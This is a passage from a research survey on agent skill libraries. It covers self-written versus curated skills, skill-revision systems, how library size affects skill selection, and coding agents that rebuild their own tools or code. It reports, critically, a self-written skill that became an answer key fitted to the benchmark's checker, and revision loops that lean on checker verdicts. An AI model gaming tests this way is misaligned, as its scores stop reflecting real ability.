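| 3 | 57.33% | +2.01 | +3.8 | +4.5 |
| 4 | 57.38% | +0.05 | +5.2 | +2.1 |
| 5 | 58.05% | +0.67 | +5.8 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 59.36% | +1.31 | +6.2 | – |

The average rose at every stage, but the gains neither grew nor shrank steadily. The first three updates added 4.15 points in total, and the last three added 2.03. Six gains are too few and too uneven to establish a slowdown, but they show no sign of acceleration.

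Feng and colleagues conclude that the skills generalise beyond the questions that produced them. The first three updates support this, since the gain on unused groups rose to 4.5 points. After that, most of the gain on unused groups disappeared, while the gain on used groups kept growing. The sixth group shows the same pattern on a fixed set of questions. It was 4.2 points above its starting score after the third update, 0.2 points above it after the fifth, and 4.9 points above it once its own failures had gone into the skills. The later updates may have fitted the skills more closely to familiar questions. But only one or two unused groups remained by then, so the drop could also be an accident of how one group responded.

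The teacher also supplied much of the knowledge. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, and the teacher was a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. From the points where SkillPivot stepped in, the larger model completed 56.2% of the failed attempts, compared with 37.4% when Qwen3-32B was its own teacher. SkillPivot also uses the correct answers to locate mistakes and confirm the teacher's solutions. An agent working alone on new tasks would have neither a stronger teacher nor the correct answers, so the curve probably overstates how fast its skills would improve.

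Feng and colleagues also ran SkillPivot for six rounds on WildClawBench, another set of agent tasks, and success rose from 34.4% to 73.0%. Each round improved and tested the skills on the same full set of tasks, so the result mainly measures improvement through practice on those tasks. Even so, the gain per round fell from 16.5 percentage points in the second round to 2.6 in the sixth.

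## Skills written by agents compared with skills written by people

An agent can write its own skills or use skills written by someone who knows the work. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that skills written by people helped agents a great deal, while agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. Later researchers report that agents can write better skills than people, but in their experiments the agent could try out a skill and revise it.

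### How SkillsBench tests a skill

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. When the agent finishes, a test script checks the output against fixed conditions, such as a number being within a set tolerance. The agent passes only if every condition holds, and the grading doesn't use a model.

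Each task comes with curated skills, which are packages that people wrote or selected and then reviewed. A skill must cover a class of tasks and may not include the task's file names, constants or expected answers. In one task, the agent must find which river stations had floods. Without skills, agents usually tried a simple threshold or the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. The curated skill gives the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the function calls that fit it to data. With it, agents passed 68.5% of the time.

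Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts per task. Curated skills raised the mean pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The average pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points, often because the skill prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed.

The average gain is probably larger than most users would see. Reviewers accepted a task only if skills made it significantly easier, and the benchmark's skills scored an average of 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills. The skills' writers may also have known more about what the checker tests. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found, for example, a skill that gives the exact file format the checker inspects, a detail that an agent with only the task would have to guess.

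### Skills written before the first attempt

To test self-written skills, Li and colleagues used two separate sessions of the same agent. The first session received the task and a general guide from Anthropic on how to write skills, but not the curated skills. They instructed it to write skill packages for this type of task without solving the task itself. The second session then attempted the task with those packages but no memory of the first session.

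The table shows pass rates for the three configurations in this test, with the change relative to running without skills in brackets. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Skills available | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-written | 34.9% (−8.1) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |
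| Curated | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

Other tests found smaller losses or none. The first version of SkillsBench reported an average change of −1.3 points, but it tested five other configurations and had the agent write its notes and solve the task in one session. In *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote skills in advance for 207 tasks from SkillsBench and two similar benchmarks. GPT-5.5 solved 90 tasks with its own skills and 88 without, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90 and 85, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 71 and 73. These are single runs, and differences this small could easily be chance. None of these experiments found a gain close to what curated skills provide, but the size of the loss in the later version of SkillsBench may depend on how Li and colleagues ran the test.

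### What went wrong in individual runs

Li and colleagues read a dozen runs to find out why the self-written skills did so badly. They chose runs with extreme results, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent didn't list, read or mention the packages, which makes the benchmark a poor test of what they contained. An unread package shouldn't lower the score, yet these two configurations lost the most points. Agents may have opened their packages more often in the unaudited runs. Missing runs may also account for a little of the loss. Three of 261 runs are missing for Codex and eight for Gemini CLI, which could lower their scores by about one and three points if missing runs count as failures.

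In Claude Code, both sessions ran in the same container, and writing the skill could interfere with the task. One task was to convert a 3D model to another file format. The first session produced a correct file and checked it, but saved it in a temporary folder because it was instructed not to solve the task. The log ends before the session finished writing the skill. The run failed the task, which the same agent had passed without skills.

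Some agents did read their packages but trusted them too much. In one task, the agent had to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The self-written skill included a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres and a script to convert them. In both attempts, the agent ran the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, though every other step was right. The curated skill contains an instruction not to assume millimetres. Ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes the mistake more understandable than the score alone would.

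The clearest success for a self-written skill came from an answer key for fixing a web page whose contents jumped around as it loaded. Claude Code passed every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. The first session had written the skill inside the container where the grading took place. The skill named the components at fault, listed every page element that the checker inspects, and gave the order in which to fix them, so it would be of little use on any other page.

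Opus 4.7 also ran at different effort settings, "max" with self-written skills and "high" without them. Extra effort normally helps, so this probably doesn't explain the loss. A more important limitation is that the agents wrote their skills before they had solved anything. AWM and ASI, the web-agent systems, build a skill from an attempt that appears to have succeeded. The SkillsBench result is for untested advice, so it doesn't carry over to skills drawn from successful work.

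### Three ways to revise a skill after using it

In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), one session of a model writes a skill package and uses it on the task. A second session sees the task and the output, but not the skill, and writes tests for the output. If a test fails, the second session explains the failure and suggests a fix, and the first repairs the skill. Once the output passes every test, the agent uses the skill again in a fresh container, and the benchmark's checker judges the result. If the result fails, the first session learns only that it failed, and the second writes stricter tests. The process stops when the result passes, or after five benchmark checks or 15 repairs.

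With Claude Opus 4.6, these skills raised the pass rate from 30.6% to 71.1%, compared with 53.5% for curated skills. Before any revision, using the skills worked about as well as using none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can write better skills than people can, because skills written by people reflect how people work and may not suit a model.

Tan and colleagues propose coverage-guided evolution, a method that looks for the instruction that caused a failure. Suppose a skill tells the agent to report the total of all orders in dollars. Because every order is in euros, the agent doesn't convert them and reports the total in euros. After the run, a model labels each instruction as followed, not followed or not relevant to what happened, and it labels the dollar instruction as not followed. Another session of the model uses the labels, the record of the run and the checker's feedback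 to work out why, then rewrites the instruction to require dollars even when all the orders share one currency. The system, SkillPlumber, makes up to five revisions and stops once a run passes.

*SelfEvoSkill* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises skills without using the benchmark's checker. The system starts with an existing skill, apparently the curated one, and runs the agent on the task with and without it. Using twelve fixed prompts, a model compares the two runs and decides which passages of the skill to keep or change. A script also checks each result against requirements stated in the task, such as file names and column headings. In one case, the agent had to remove identifying details from a paper while keeping at least 60% of the text. The skill required at least 80%, so it rejected valid results. SelfEvoSkill lowered the threshold to 60%, and the score on that task rose from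 0 to 1.

The table compares the three systems on SkillsBench. The pass rates aren't a ranking, because the models, task versions and scoring rules differ.

| | CoEvoSkills | SkillPlumber | SelfEvoSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Source of feedback | Model-written tests, then the checker's pass or fail | Labels for each instruction and the checker's feedback | Paired runs and checks taken from the task text |
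| Benchmark's checker guides revision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test on new tasks | No | No | No |
| Score without skills | 30.6% | 44.8% | 40.9% |
| Score with revised skills | 71.1% | 67.8% | 73.9% |
| Gain in points | 40.5 | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Work per task | Average of 4.1 rounds of model-written tests and 2.4 official checks | Average of 3.3 revisions per failed task, about 10 million tokens | Up to 10 agent runs per revised skill, with two skills per task |

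CoEvoSkills keeps the contents of the official tests hidden, but it still uses the verdict from those tests to decide when to stop revising and which version to keep. A person who can hand in the same exam five times, and is told each time whether every answer was right, has a large advantage over someone who hands it in once. The people who wrote the curated skills also had to cover a whole class of tasks, while each CoEvoSkills package serves only the task it was tested on.

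Tan and colleagues report that CoEvoSkills also had help from people, because its published version includes a background document for each task that its creators wrote and audited. They reran the system without these documents, using GPT-5.5 and starting from the same self-written skills as SkillPlumber. It passed 59.8% of tasks, a gain of 15 points over using no skills, compared with 40.5 points for the published version. The different model and starting point may explain part of the difference, and Tan and colleagues say their result doesn't apply to the original design.

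All three systems revised and tested each skill on the same task. Zhang and colleagues also gave the skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 to six other models, whose scores rose by 35 to 44 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 10.4% to 54.5%. The skills therefore contain information that other models can use, but this doesn't show that they would help with other tasks, because skills that only recorded the answers would also raise the other models' scores.

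A test on new tasks would be easy to set up. SkillLearnBench, another benchmark Tan and colleagues used, groups its tasks into families, so researchers could revise a skill on one task in a family and test it on the others. Tan and colleagues treated each task separately because they aimed to repair skills for repeated use on the same task.

### How much of the gain is luck

An agent that keeps revising a skill until it passes gets several attempts, and one may succeed even if the revisions did nothing. Tan and colleagues measured this effect by rerunning GPT-5.5's unrevised skills. The skills passed 35 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks on the first run and another 16 at least once in five more runs, for a total of 51. SkillPlumber passed 59, or 24 more than the first run, so rerunning the unrevised skills would have produced about two-thirds of its apparent improvement.

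Tan and colleagues also ran the final skills for the 52 tasks that had failed at first three more times each, without further changes. The table includes SkillRevise, an older method that uses a stored list of repair principles to diagnose each failure before a model rewrites the skill.

| Skills | Tasks solved during revision | Average solved per rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Unrevised | 0 | 7.0 |
| SkillRevise | 17 | 7.3 |
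| CoEvoSkills, without background documents | 17 | 13.0 |
| SkillPlumber, without instruction labels | 19 | 17.0 |
| SkillPlumber | 24 | 22.0 |

SkillRevise's improvement almost disappeared, while most of SkillPlumber's remained. Revision can therefore produce skills that work reliably on the task they were made for. The instruction labels added five tasks per rerun, but given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from 0.3 to 9.7 tasks.

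The reruns also allow a rough comparison with human skills. With the unrevised skills, an average of 31.2 of the 87 tasks passed per rerun. Adding the 15 tasks gained through revision gives about 46, or 53%. GPT-5.5 passed 45% in a single run without skills, so the repeatable gain is closer to 8 points than 23. In Li and colleagues' experiment, curated skills raised the pass rate of the same model and scaffold from 46.8% to 66.5%, averaged over three attempts. That experiment used a higher effort setting, and my 53% figure combines two sets of reruns, but the comparison doesn't suggest that SkillPlumber's skills are better than people's.

 

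Revision also uses a lot of tokens. SkillPlumber used about 517 million on the 52 failed tasks, or roughly 10 million each. One ordinary attempt took about 1.3 million, so revising a skill used as many tokens as seven or eight further attempts. The test with five retries therefore somewhat favored SkillPlumber, and its lead of eight tasks might shrink if both methods used the same number of tokens. In the break-even formula given earlier, M is about 10 million tokens, which is worth using only if the same task, or a very similar one, comes up again.

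SkillPlumber includes a strategy library that could in principle make later skills easier to build. After every three tasks, a separate session records strategies for diagnosing failures and editing skills, and the agent can consult them on later tasks. A library that helps an agent improve its other skills is close to what compounding requires. The agent cited these strategies in most of its decisions, but those decisions were no more likely than others to lead to a successful revision. SkillPlumber repaired 24 of the 52 tasks with the strategy library and 23 without it. This is another case of frequent reuse with little measurable benefit, although 52 tasks may be too few for such a library to become useful.

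### Revising skills when no checker exists

Most work outside benchmarks has no test script, so SelfEvoSkill's result matters more for everyday use than the other two. It scored 73.9%, which was 33 points higher than with no skills. The curated skills alone accounted for 15.8 of those points, and revision added the other 17.2.

The scoring rule makes these figures higher than a typical run would produce. Gao and colleagues made two attempts at each task and kept the higher score, so an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would score about 75%. They applied this rule to all three conditions, which makes the differences between conditions fairer than the scores themselves. But the two SelfEvoSkill attempts used two separately revised skills, while the other conditions repeated the same setup. If revision sometimes helps and sometimes does harm, keeping the higher score hides much of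 the harm.

Gao and colleagues also tested parts of the method with another model, GLM-5.2. The version that compared runs with and without the skill scored 4.6 points higher than the version that compared two runs that both used it. That is about four tasks, so the difference could be chance. Repeated revision scored 9 points higher than a single round, which is stronger evidence that the agent learned something useful from trying its changes.

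Checks taken from the task text can catch a missing file or a wrong column heading, but they can't catch every wrong answer. In a task about scheduling power plants, the version that compared two runs that both used the skill attributed a failure to the skill and rewrote it. The new skill passed the structural checks, but its result scored 0 on the benchmark. Better instructions also have limited value if the agent doesn't follow them. Gao and colleagues examined 25 cases that still failed after revision, and in 14 of them the skill contained the right guidance but the agent didn't carry it out correctly.

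A weak model has more trouble because it may be unable to recognise its own mistakes. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) reports that a weak model that both wrote and checked its own skills could do worse than it did with no skills. The paper's system, reSolve, is designed to prevent this. It raised one model's score on SkillsBench from 26.9% to 44.0% without starting from any curated skills.

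Voyager's judge could at least check what the agent was carrying in the game. Many office and research tasks offer no such evidence, so someone has to supply it, for example by working out a few answers by hand. Tan and colleagues suggest applying their instruction labels, which don't require a known outcome, to records of everyday use. This could reveal which instructions agents ignore, but not which are wrong. In the 3D scan task, the agent followed its skill's advice about millimetres in both attempts, so the label would have been "followed" each time.

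## How the size of a library helps and hinders

An agent gains nothing from a good skill it can't find in its library. Each skill it stores may shorten a later task, but it also gives the agent one more option to consider. A larger library helps only if the first effect is bigger than the second.

### Shorter programs and more choices

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a program that tries every possible sequence of its basic operations. If it has 10 operations, a solution with eight steps is one of 10^8, or 100 million, sequences of that length. Adding a helper, a stored function that performs four of those steps, shortens the solution to five steps, the helper and the four remaining operations. The helper also raises the number of options at each step to 11, but the number of possible sequences still falls to 11^5, or 161,051.

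But suppose the library holds 30 helpers and only that one is useful for this task. Each step then has 40 options, and 40^5 is about 1.02 × 10^8, so the 29 useless helpers cancel the whole advantage.

More generally, let B be the number of basic operations and N the number of helpers. Let L be the length of the solution without helpers and S its length with them. The library makes the search smaller if

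(B + N)^S < B^L, or N < B^(L/S) − B

In the example, the limit is 10^(8/5) − 10, or just under 30 helpers. If a second helper replaced the other four steps, the solution would have only two steps, and the library could hold almost 10,000 helpers before the search was as large as it was without them. If the original helper replaced four steps of a 16-step solution, the limit would be about seven. So a library's useful size depends on how much of each task its helpers cover. Helpers built from other helpers can cover more of a task, which is one way that building on old skills could make up for the growing number of choices.

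For a language model, the number of skills that look plausible matters more than the total number in the library, because its training lets it dismiss most options at once. Thirty helpers for cooking websites would hardly hinder an agent that is adding up invoices, but thirty slightly different date readers might. Suppose the model makes the right choice 90% of the time at each step, and one wrong choice ruins the solution. A helper that shortens the solution from eight steps to five would then raise the chance of success from 43% to 59%. The helper would stop being worth having if the larger library reduced the chance of a right choice at each step from 90% to below about 84.5%.

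A well-chosen library can keep solutions short as problems get more complex. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), 60 people rebuilt a series of black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid. They combined basic shapes using operations such as "add" and "reflect", and could save any intermediate pattern as a helper for later puzzles. Later patterns needed more basic operations, but people kept solving them in about three to five steps. A blind search without helpers ran out of computing budget at the seventh puzzle in one of the two series and the ninth in the other.

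### Choosing what to store

DreamCoder, a program-writing system by Ellis and colleagues, chooses its helpers by compression. It alternates between solving tasks and looking through its solutions for code that recurs. It turns the recurring code into functions, so that it could write the same solutions more briefly. Hernandez Cano and colleagues give the usual measure of what a set of helpers saves:

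saving = sum over all helpers of (size of the helper × number of past solutions that contain it)

A helper's size is the number of basic elements in it. A helper of size 4 that appears in 10 solutions saves 40 elements, and one of size 12 that appears in three solutions saves 36. If one helper is inside another, only the outer one counts in that solution.

This simple measure ignores the space needed to store a helper, so a helper of size 50 that appears in only one solution would score 50 and beat both. LEGO-Prover's long lemma about a single contest problem was that kind of helper. Finding the best helpers is also hard. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that choosing even one best helper is NP-complete in a simplified setting, so no known method is fast in every case.

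LILO, a later system by Grand and colleagues, also compresses past code, then gives the functions it extracts readable names and descriptions. The names and descriptions help a language model, which usually has to choose a function by what it appears to do.

DreamCoder and LILO choose helpers that would have shortened their solutions to tasks they have already solved. That works well if future tasks resemble past ones. Hernandez Cano and colleagues propose that people instead choose helpers for the tasks they expect, and they designed two series of puzzles to test this, each given to 30 people.

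In one series, each pattern extended an earlier one, so saving past solutions was enough. In the other, patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part. One pattern might add a shape to this part, and the next might subtract the shape from it. Someone who noticed the shared part could save it for the rest of the group.

The researchers then measured how much each set of helpers would compress the whole series, including puzzles still to come. In the series where patterns extended earlier ones, people and a DreamCoder-style program both did almost as well as an ideal choice made with hindsight. In the grouped series, people's choices stayed close to the ideal and were better than those of the program and GPT-5.2, which could also save helpers.

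This result fits the idea that people look ahead, but the researchers didn't test that directly, because they didn't build a program that predicts future tasks. They also pooled the helpers that participants saved most often, which removes individual mistakes and may make people look better than a typical participant.

The grouped series also shows that it matters what a library stores. One program saved only its finished solutions, much as Voyager does. It completed the series in which patterns extended earlier ones, but it failed from the ninth puzzle onward in the grouped series because it needed shared pieces of solutions, which it had never stored.

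### How often a model picks the right skill

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Xiaoxiao Li (2026) directly measured how a library's size affects an agent's ability to choose the right skill. Li created 200 short skill descriptions, five in each of 40 categories. One was "Calculate Sum: Calculate the sum of the given numbers". For each test, Li drew a library of 5 to 200 skills at random and generated tasks that each matched one of them. GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini received the whole list and had to name the matching skill, but didn't carry out the task.

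Li fitted the results with the curve

accuracy = a/(1 + (N/k)^g)

Accuracy can be modeled as a/(1 + (N/k)^g), where N is the number of skills in the library, a is the accuracy with a small library, k is the library size at which accuracy has fallen to half of a, and g sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o mini, a is about 0.96, k is 91.8 and g is 1.72. With 20 skills, (20/91.8)^1.72 is about 0.073, so the predicted accuracy is 0.96/1.073, or 89%. With 200 skills, the same term is about 3.82, so the predicted accuracy is 0.96/4.82, or 20%. The measured values were about 95% and 20%, so the curve is somewhat too low for small libraries.

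A later survey, Yubo Li's *Dynamic Agent Skills*, describes a much gentler decline in this experiment, with accuracy of 92% at 64 skills, 78% at 128 and 64% at 256. The fitted curve gives 62%, 35% and 14% at those sizes. Xiaoxiao Li's paper of January 2026 didn't test any of those sizes and had only 200 skills to draw on, so the survey's numbers can't come from that version of the experiment. They may come from a later version or be a mistake.

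The fitted curve declines more gradually than the phase transition Xiaoxiao Li describes, in which accuracy holds steady up to a critical library size and then drops sharply. For GPT-4o mini, fitted accuracy falls to nine-tenths of its maximum at about 26 skills and to one-tenth at about 330.

The table shows what the curve implies for GPT-4o mini. The third column is the number of stored skills times the accuracy, which is the average number of skills the model could pick correctly when a task called for them. The last column is the expected score of an imaginary model that always finds the right category and then guesses among the skills in it.

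| Skills stored | Accuracy from the curve | Stored skills × accuracy | Right category, then a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 18 | 83% |
| 50 | 71% | 36 | 61% |
| 100 | 44% | 44 | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 20% |

The number of skills the model can pick correctly peaks at about 45, when the library holds roughly 110. Beyond that, adding skills lowers the number of useful ones, which is N in the growth rule given earlier.

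The imaginary model in the last column never picks the wrong category, yet its score is close to the real curve. Much of the decline may therefore come from having up to five related skills in each category rather than from the size of the library. A library of 200 skills from 200 unrelated categories might be much easier to use.

Li's next experiment supports this explanation. Both models chose correctly every time from a library of 20 clearly different skills. Li then added lookalikes, such as `compute_average` next to `calculate_sum`, which have similar descriptions but give different answers. Replacing half of the 20 skills with lookalikes reduced accuracy by 18% to 30%. With 10 original skills and two lookalikes for each, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o mini 37%.

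Li added between about 30 and 300 tokens of instructions to each skill in the list, and accuracy followed much the same curve whatever their length. This suggests that similar skills cause more trouble than long prompts, though the instructions came from templates and so may have been easy to ignore.

### Newer models and real skills

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, tested newer models with real SKILL.md files. The models could list, search and read the skills before choosing, and they could choose none. Zhu and colleagues began with only the skills each task required and added others until there were 50,000. They scored each choice as

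F1 = 2c/(s + r)

where s is the number of skills the model selected, r is the number the task required, and c is the number in both groups. If a task requires one skill and the model selects it along with a wrong one, F1 is 2/3.

The table shows the number of extra skills beyond which F1 stayed at least 0.10 lower, and the number at which the model selected none of the required skills on 80% of tasks.

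| Model | Lasting drop in F1 | No required skill on 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26–27 | 6,400–6,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45–46 | 35,000–35,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55–56 | not reached by 50,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 194–195 | not reached by 50,000 |

These thresholds are probably less exact than they look. The paper's failure rates for the largest libraries are all multiples of 10%, which suggests there were few test tasks. Still, the difference between Opus 4.7 and the other models is large. The two models that avoided the 80% threshold also had serious trouble with 50,000 extra skills. Opus 4.7 found none of the required skills on 40% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 found none on 60%.

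As in Xiaoxiao Li's experiment, similar skills did the most harm. With 50 extra skills, GPT-5.5's F1 was 0.84 when the extras were unrelated to the task and 0.59 when they closely resembled the required skills. Opus 4.7's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.71.

Agents can still benefit from skills when they choose among them less well. Zhu and colleagues also had agents carry out full tasks with five skills added to the required ones, three of which resembled the required skills. Opus 4.7 completed 18% of the tasks without skills, 88% with only the required skills and 80% with the extra skills added. Kimi K2.6 completed 16%, 66% and 54%. The researchers had picked tasks that agents rarely solve without the right skill, so most libraries would bring a smaller benefit.

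In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern. They gave agents in Claude Code libraries of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, one of which applied to the task. As usual with skill packages, the agent saw only names and short descriptions until it opened a skill. Results fell mostly between one skill and ten, and changed little after that. With ten or more skills, agents picked a wrong one in no more than a few percent of runs. Most failures happened because the agent didn't open any skill.

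The short descriptions seem to be part of the problem. In a comparison using Codex, Han and colleagues put the full text of the relevant skill in the agent's prompt from the start. Agents then used the skill more often, especially agents that had often overlooked it. Once agents used the skill, having the full text from the start made little difference to how well they followed its instructions. Skills with abstract names, such as `moltbook-validator`, benefited the most.

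Prompting agents to use skills more often could also lead them to use irrelevant ones. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that shared a subject with a skill but didn't require it. The models that were best at using relevant skills tended to be worse at ignoring irrelevant ones.

### Why the limits differ

The difference is partly due to what the agent was allowed to do. Xiaoxiao Li prompted the model to answer with only the name of a skill, so a failure usually meant choosing the wrong one. In *SKILL-USE*, the agent could ignore the library and try the task without it, so it could also fail by not using a skill.

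Han and colleagues chose the other skills in the library at random, so close lookalikes were probably rare, while Xiaoxiao Li's larger libraries were full of related skills. Han and colleagues also stopped at 30 skills. Three of the four models in the *SkillCoach* table didn't show a lasting drop until there were at least 45 extra skills, so flat results between 10 and 30 skills don't rule out a drop in larger libraries.

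The researchers also defined the limit differently. Xiaoxiao Li's k of 92 is the size at which accuracy has fallen by half, while Zhu and colleagues recorded the first lasting drop of 0.10. On Li's curve for GPT-4o mini, accuracy falls by 0.10 at about 26 skills, which is close to the result for DeepSeek V4 Flash and well below those for the other three models. The scores and test conditions differ, so the match may be partly chance, but the results conflict less than they first appear to. The limit depends on the model, how it searches and how similar the skills are, so the results don't support a single maximum size for a skill library.

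### Dividing the library into groups

If a model struggles with one long list, it can first choose a group of skills and then a skill within it. Xiaoxiao Li tested this with libraries of up to 120 skills in groups of three. With 60 or more skills, choosing in two steps raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

Oddly, the weaker model finished ahead, and Li doesn't explain why. The test may also exaggerate the problem with a single list. The skills in each group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one counted as correct even though another might have worked.

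In principle, grouping skills can raise the limit greatly. Suppose a model chooses correctly among 20 options 95% of the time. Two rounds of choices would let it search 400 skills with about 90% accuracy, and three rounds would cover 8,000 with about 86%. But this calculation assumes that groups are as easy to distinguish as skills. Real skills may fit in several groups, and if the model picks the wrong one, it never sees the right skill.

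Very large collections also need better search. According to Yubo Li, SkillRouter, a system for collections of about 80,000 skills, searches each skill's full text because short descriptions leave out details that matter, and then ranks the candidates again. Graph of Skills uses links between skills that depend on each other, and in libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills it maintained performance with fewer tokens.

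An agent that finds the right skill may still not use it well. On SRA, a benchmark with 26,262 skills, agents loaded skills at similar rates whether or not the right one was available, and whether or not they needed one. Yubo Li concludes that better organisation can delay the decline, but nobody has shown a general way to remove it.

### Merging and pruning

An agent can also keep its library small by merging similar skills and deleting poor ones. SCAFFOLD did better with this step, as described earlier, and so did AutoRefine, a system that Yubo Li discusses. Without regular merging and pruning, AutoRefine's pass rate on a travel-planning test fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. Its library grew to 4.5 times the size, and utilisation fell from 71% to 8%. If utilisation means the share of stored skills that the agent uses, an agent that used 71 skills out of 100 with this step would use 36 out of 450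 without it.

SkillOps, another system in the survey, checks its library for skills that are redundant, broken or incompatible. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it succeeded 79.5% of the time with this maintenance and 71.9% without it. Adding the maintenance to other systems that rely heavily on retrieval brought smaller gains of 0.68 to 2.90 points. These results measure how well agents perform tasks, but not whether a tidier library lets them acquire new skills faster.

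Maintenance can also damage a library by rewriting good instructions after the agent carries them out badly. EmbodiSkill, a system for agents that act in physical or simulated environments, therefore checks whether a failure came from the skill or its execution before rewriting anything.

Deleting a skill is riskier when other skills depend on it. If an agent removed `read_date` from the invoice library, `days_late` would stop working. Compounding would need these dependencies, but they also make a library harder to prune safely.

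Past use is an imperfect guide to what an agent should delete. A skill for preparing an annual tax return might go unused for 11 months and then be essential. Hernandez Cano and colleagues found the same weakness in programs that choose helpers only by compressing past solutions. A small library chosen for last month's work may not suit the agent if the work changes.

### Moving instructions into code

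Another way to reduce the burden of a library is to replace written instructions with code that carries them out. SkillSmith, which Yubo Li describes briefly, compiles skill packages into smaller interfaces, so the agent has less to read when it uses a skill. Amazon's warehouse agent similarly saved tokens by using ready-made tools.

This mostly saves work after the agent has chosen a skill. Xiaoxiao Li found that the length of the instructions had no clear effect on the choice, so shortening them may not help an agent find the right skill in a crowded library. Code can make the choice easier if one function replaces several skills. For example, a date reader with a setting for the country's date format could replace separate American, British and German versions.

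## Coding agents that rebuild their own tools

Most of the agents described so far could add to a library, but not change the code that searched it or ran the loop. A coding agent can change that code too, because its scaffold is a program. Writing `read_date` gives the invoice agent a tool for reading dates, whereas improving the code it uses to edit files affects every later task, including later edits to its own code. An agent that gets better at programming might therefore get better at improving itself, which would be a direct form of compounding.

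Other coding agents write tools only for the problem they are working on. Both kinds have mostly been tested on the same benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of what is wrong, and hidden tests check whether its changes work. SWE-bench Pro is a harder set in several programming languages, and Polyglot has shorter exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Python.

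### Tools that last for one problem

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that lets a model do little besides run terminal commands. It adds instructions for writing tools as scripts and a message after each step that prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help.

Many of the resulting tools replace awkward terminal commands. For example, the standard command `sed` gives no warning if the text it should replace isn't in the file, so an agent may miss a failed edit. The agent's own editing tool prints a warning. The agent's search tool skips irrelevant folders and shows only the first 20 matches, which keeps the context short. Other tools suit a single project, such as a script that displays library catalogue records in readable form.

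The agent discards its tools when it finishes a problem, so nothing accumulates. Xia and colleagues suggest that future work could save them as skills. The table shows what the tools added on SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost per problem in brackets.

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% ($0.04) | 63.0% ($0.05) | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% ($0.28) | 68.4% ($0.27) | 3.4 |
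| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% ($0.56) | 75.4% ($0.68) | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% ($0.46) | 77.4% ($0.48) | 3.2 |

Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but all four models improved, and GPT-5 did so without costing more. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of problems, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines with tools written by people.

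The tools may not explain the whole gain. On a sample of 50 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without making tools, 64% when only the opening instructions mentioned them, and 76% with the reminder after each step. The reminder raised the number of tools only from 2.9 to 3.3 per problem. It may have led to better tools or helped by making the model review its progress.

GPT-5 Nano, a weak model, fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 problems because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

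### An agent that edits its own code

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system that saves every version of its agent in an archive along with that version's test results. The best version so far looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. SICA then tests the copy on a set of benchmarks and adds it to the archive.

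"Best" here includes speed and cost. For each problem, the agent scores

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, time/300 s))

where p is its benchmark score from 0 to 1. An agent that solves a problem in 150 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. If a later version solves it in 75 seconds for $1, the score rises to about 0.91, although the agent can't do anything new. SICA stops any attempt after 300 seconds and halves its score.

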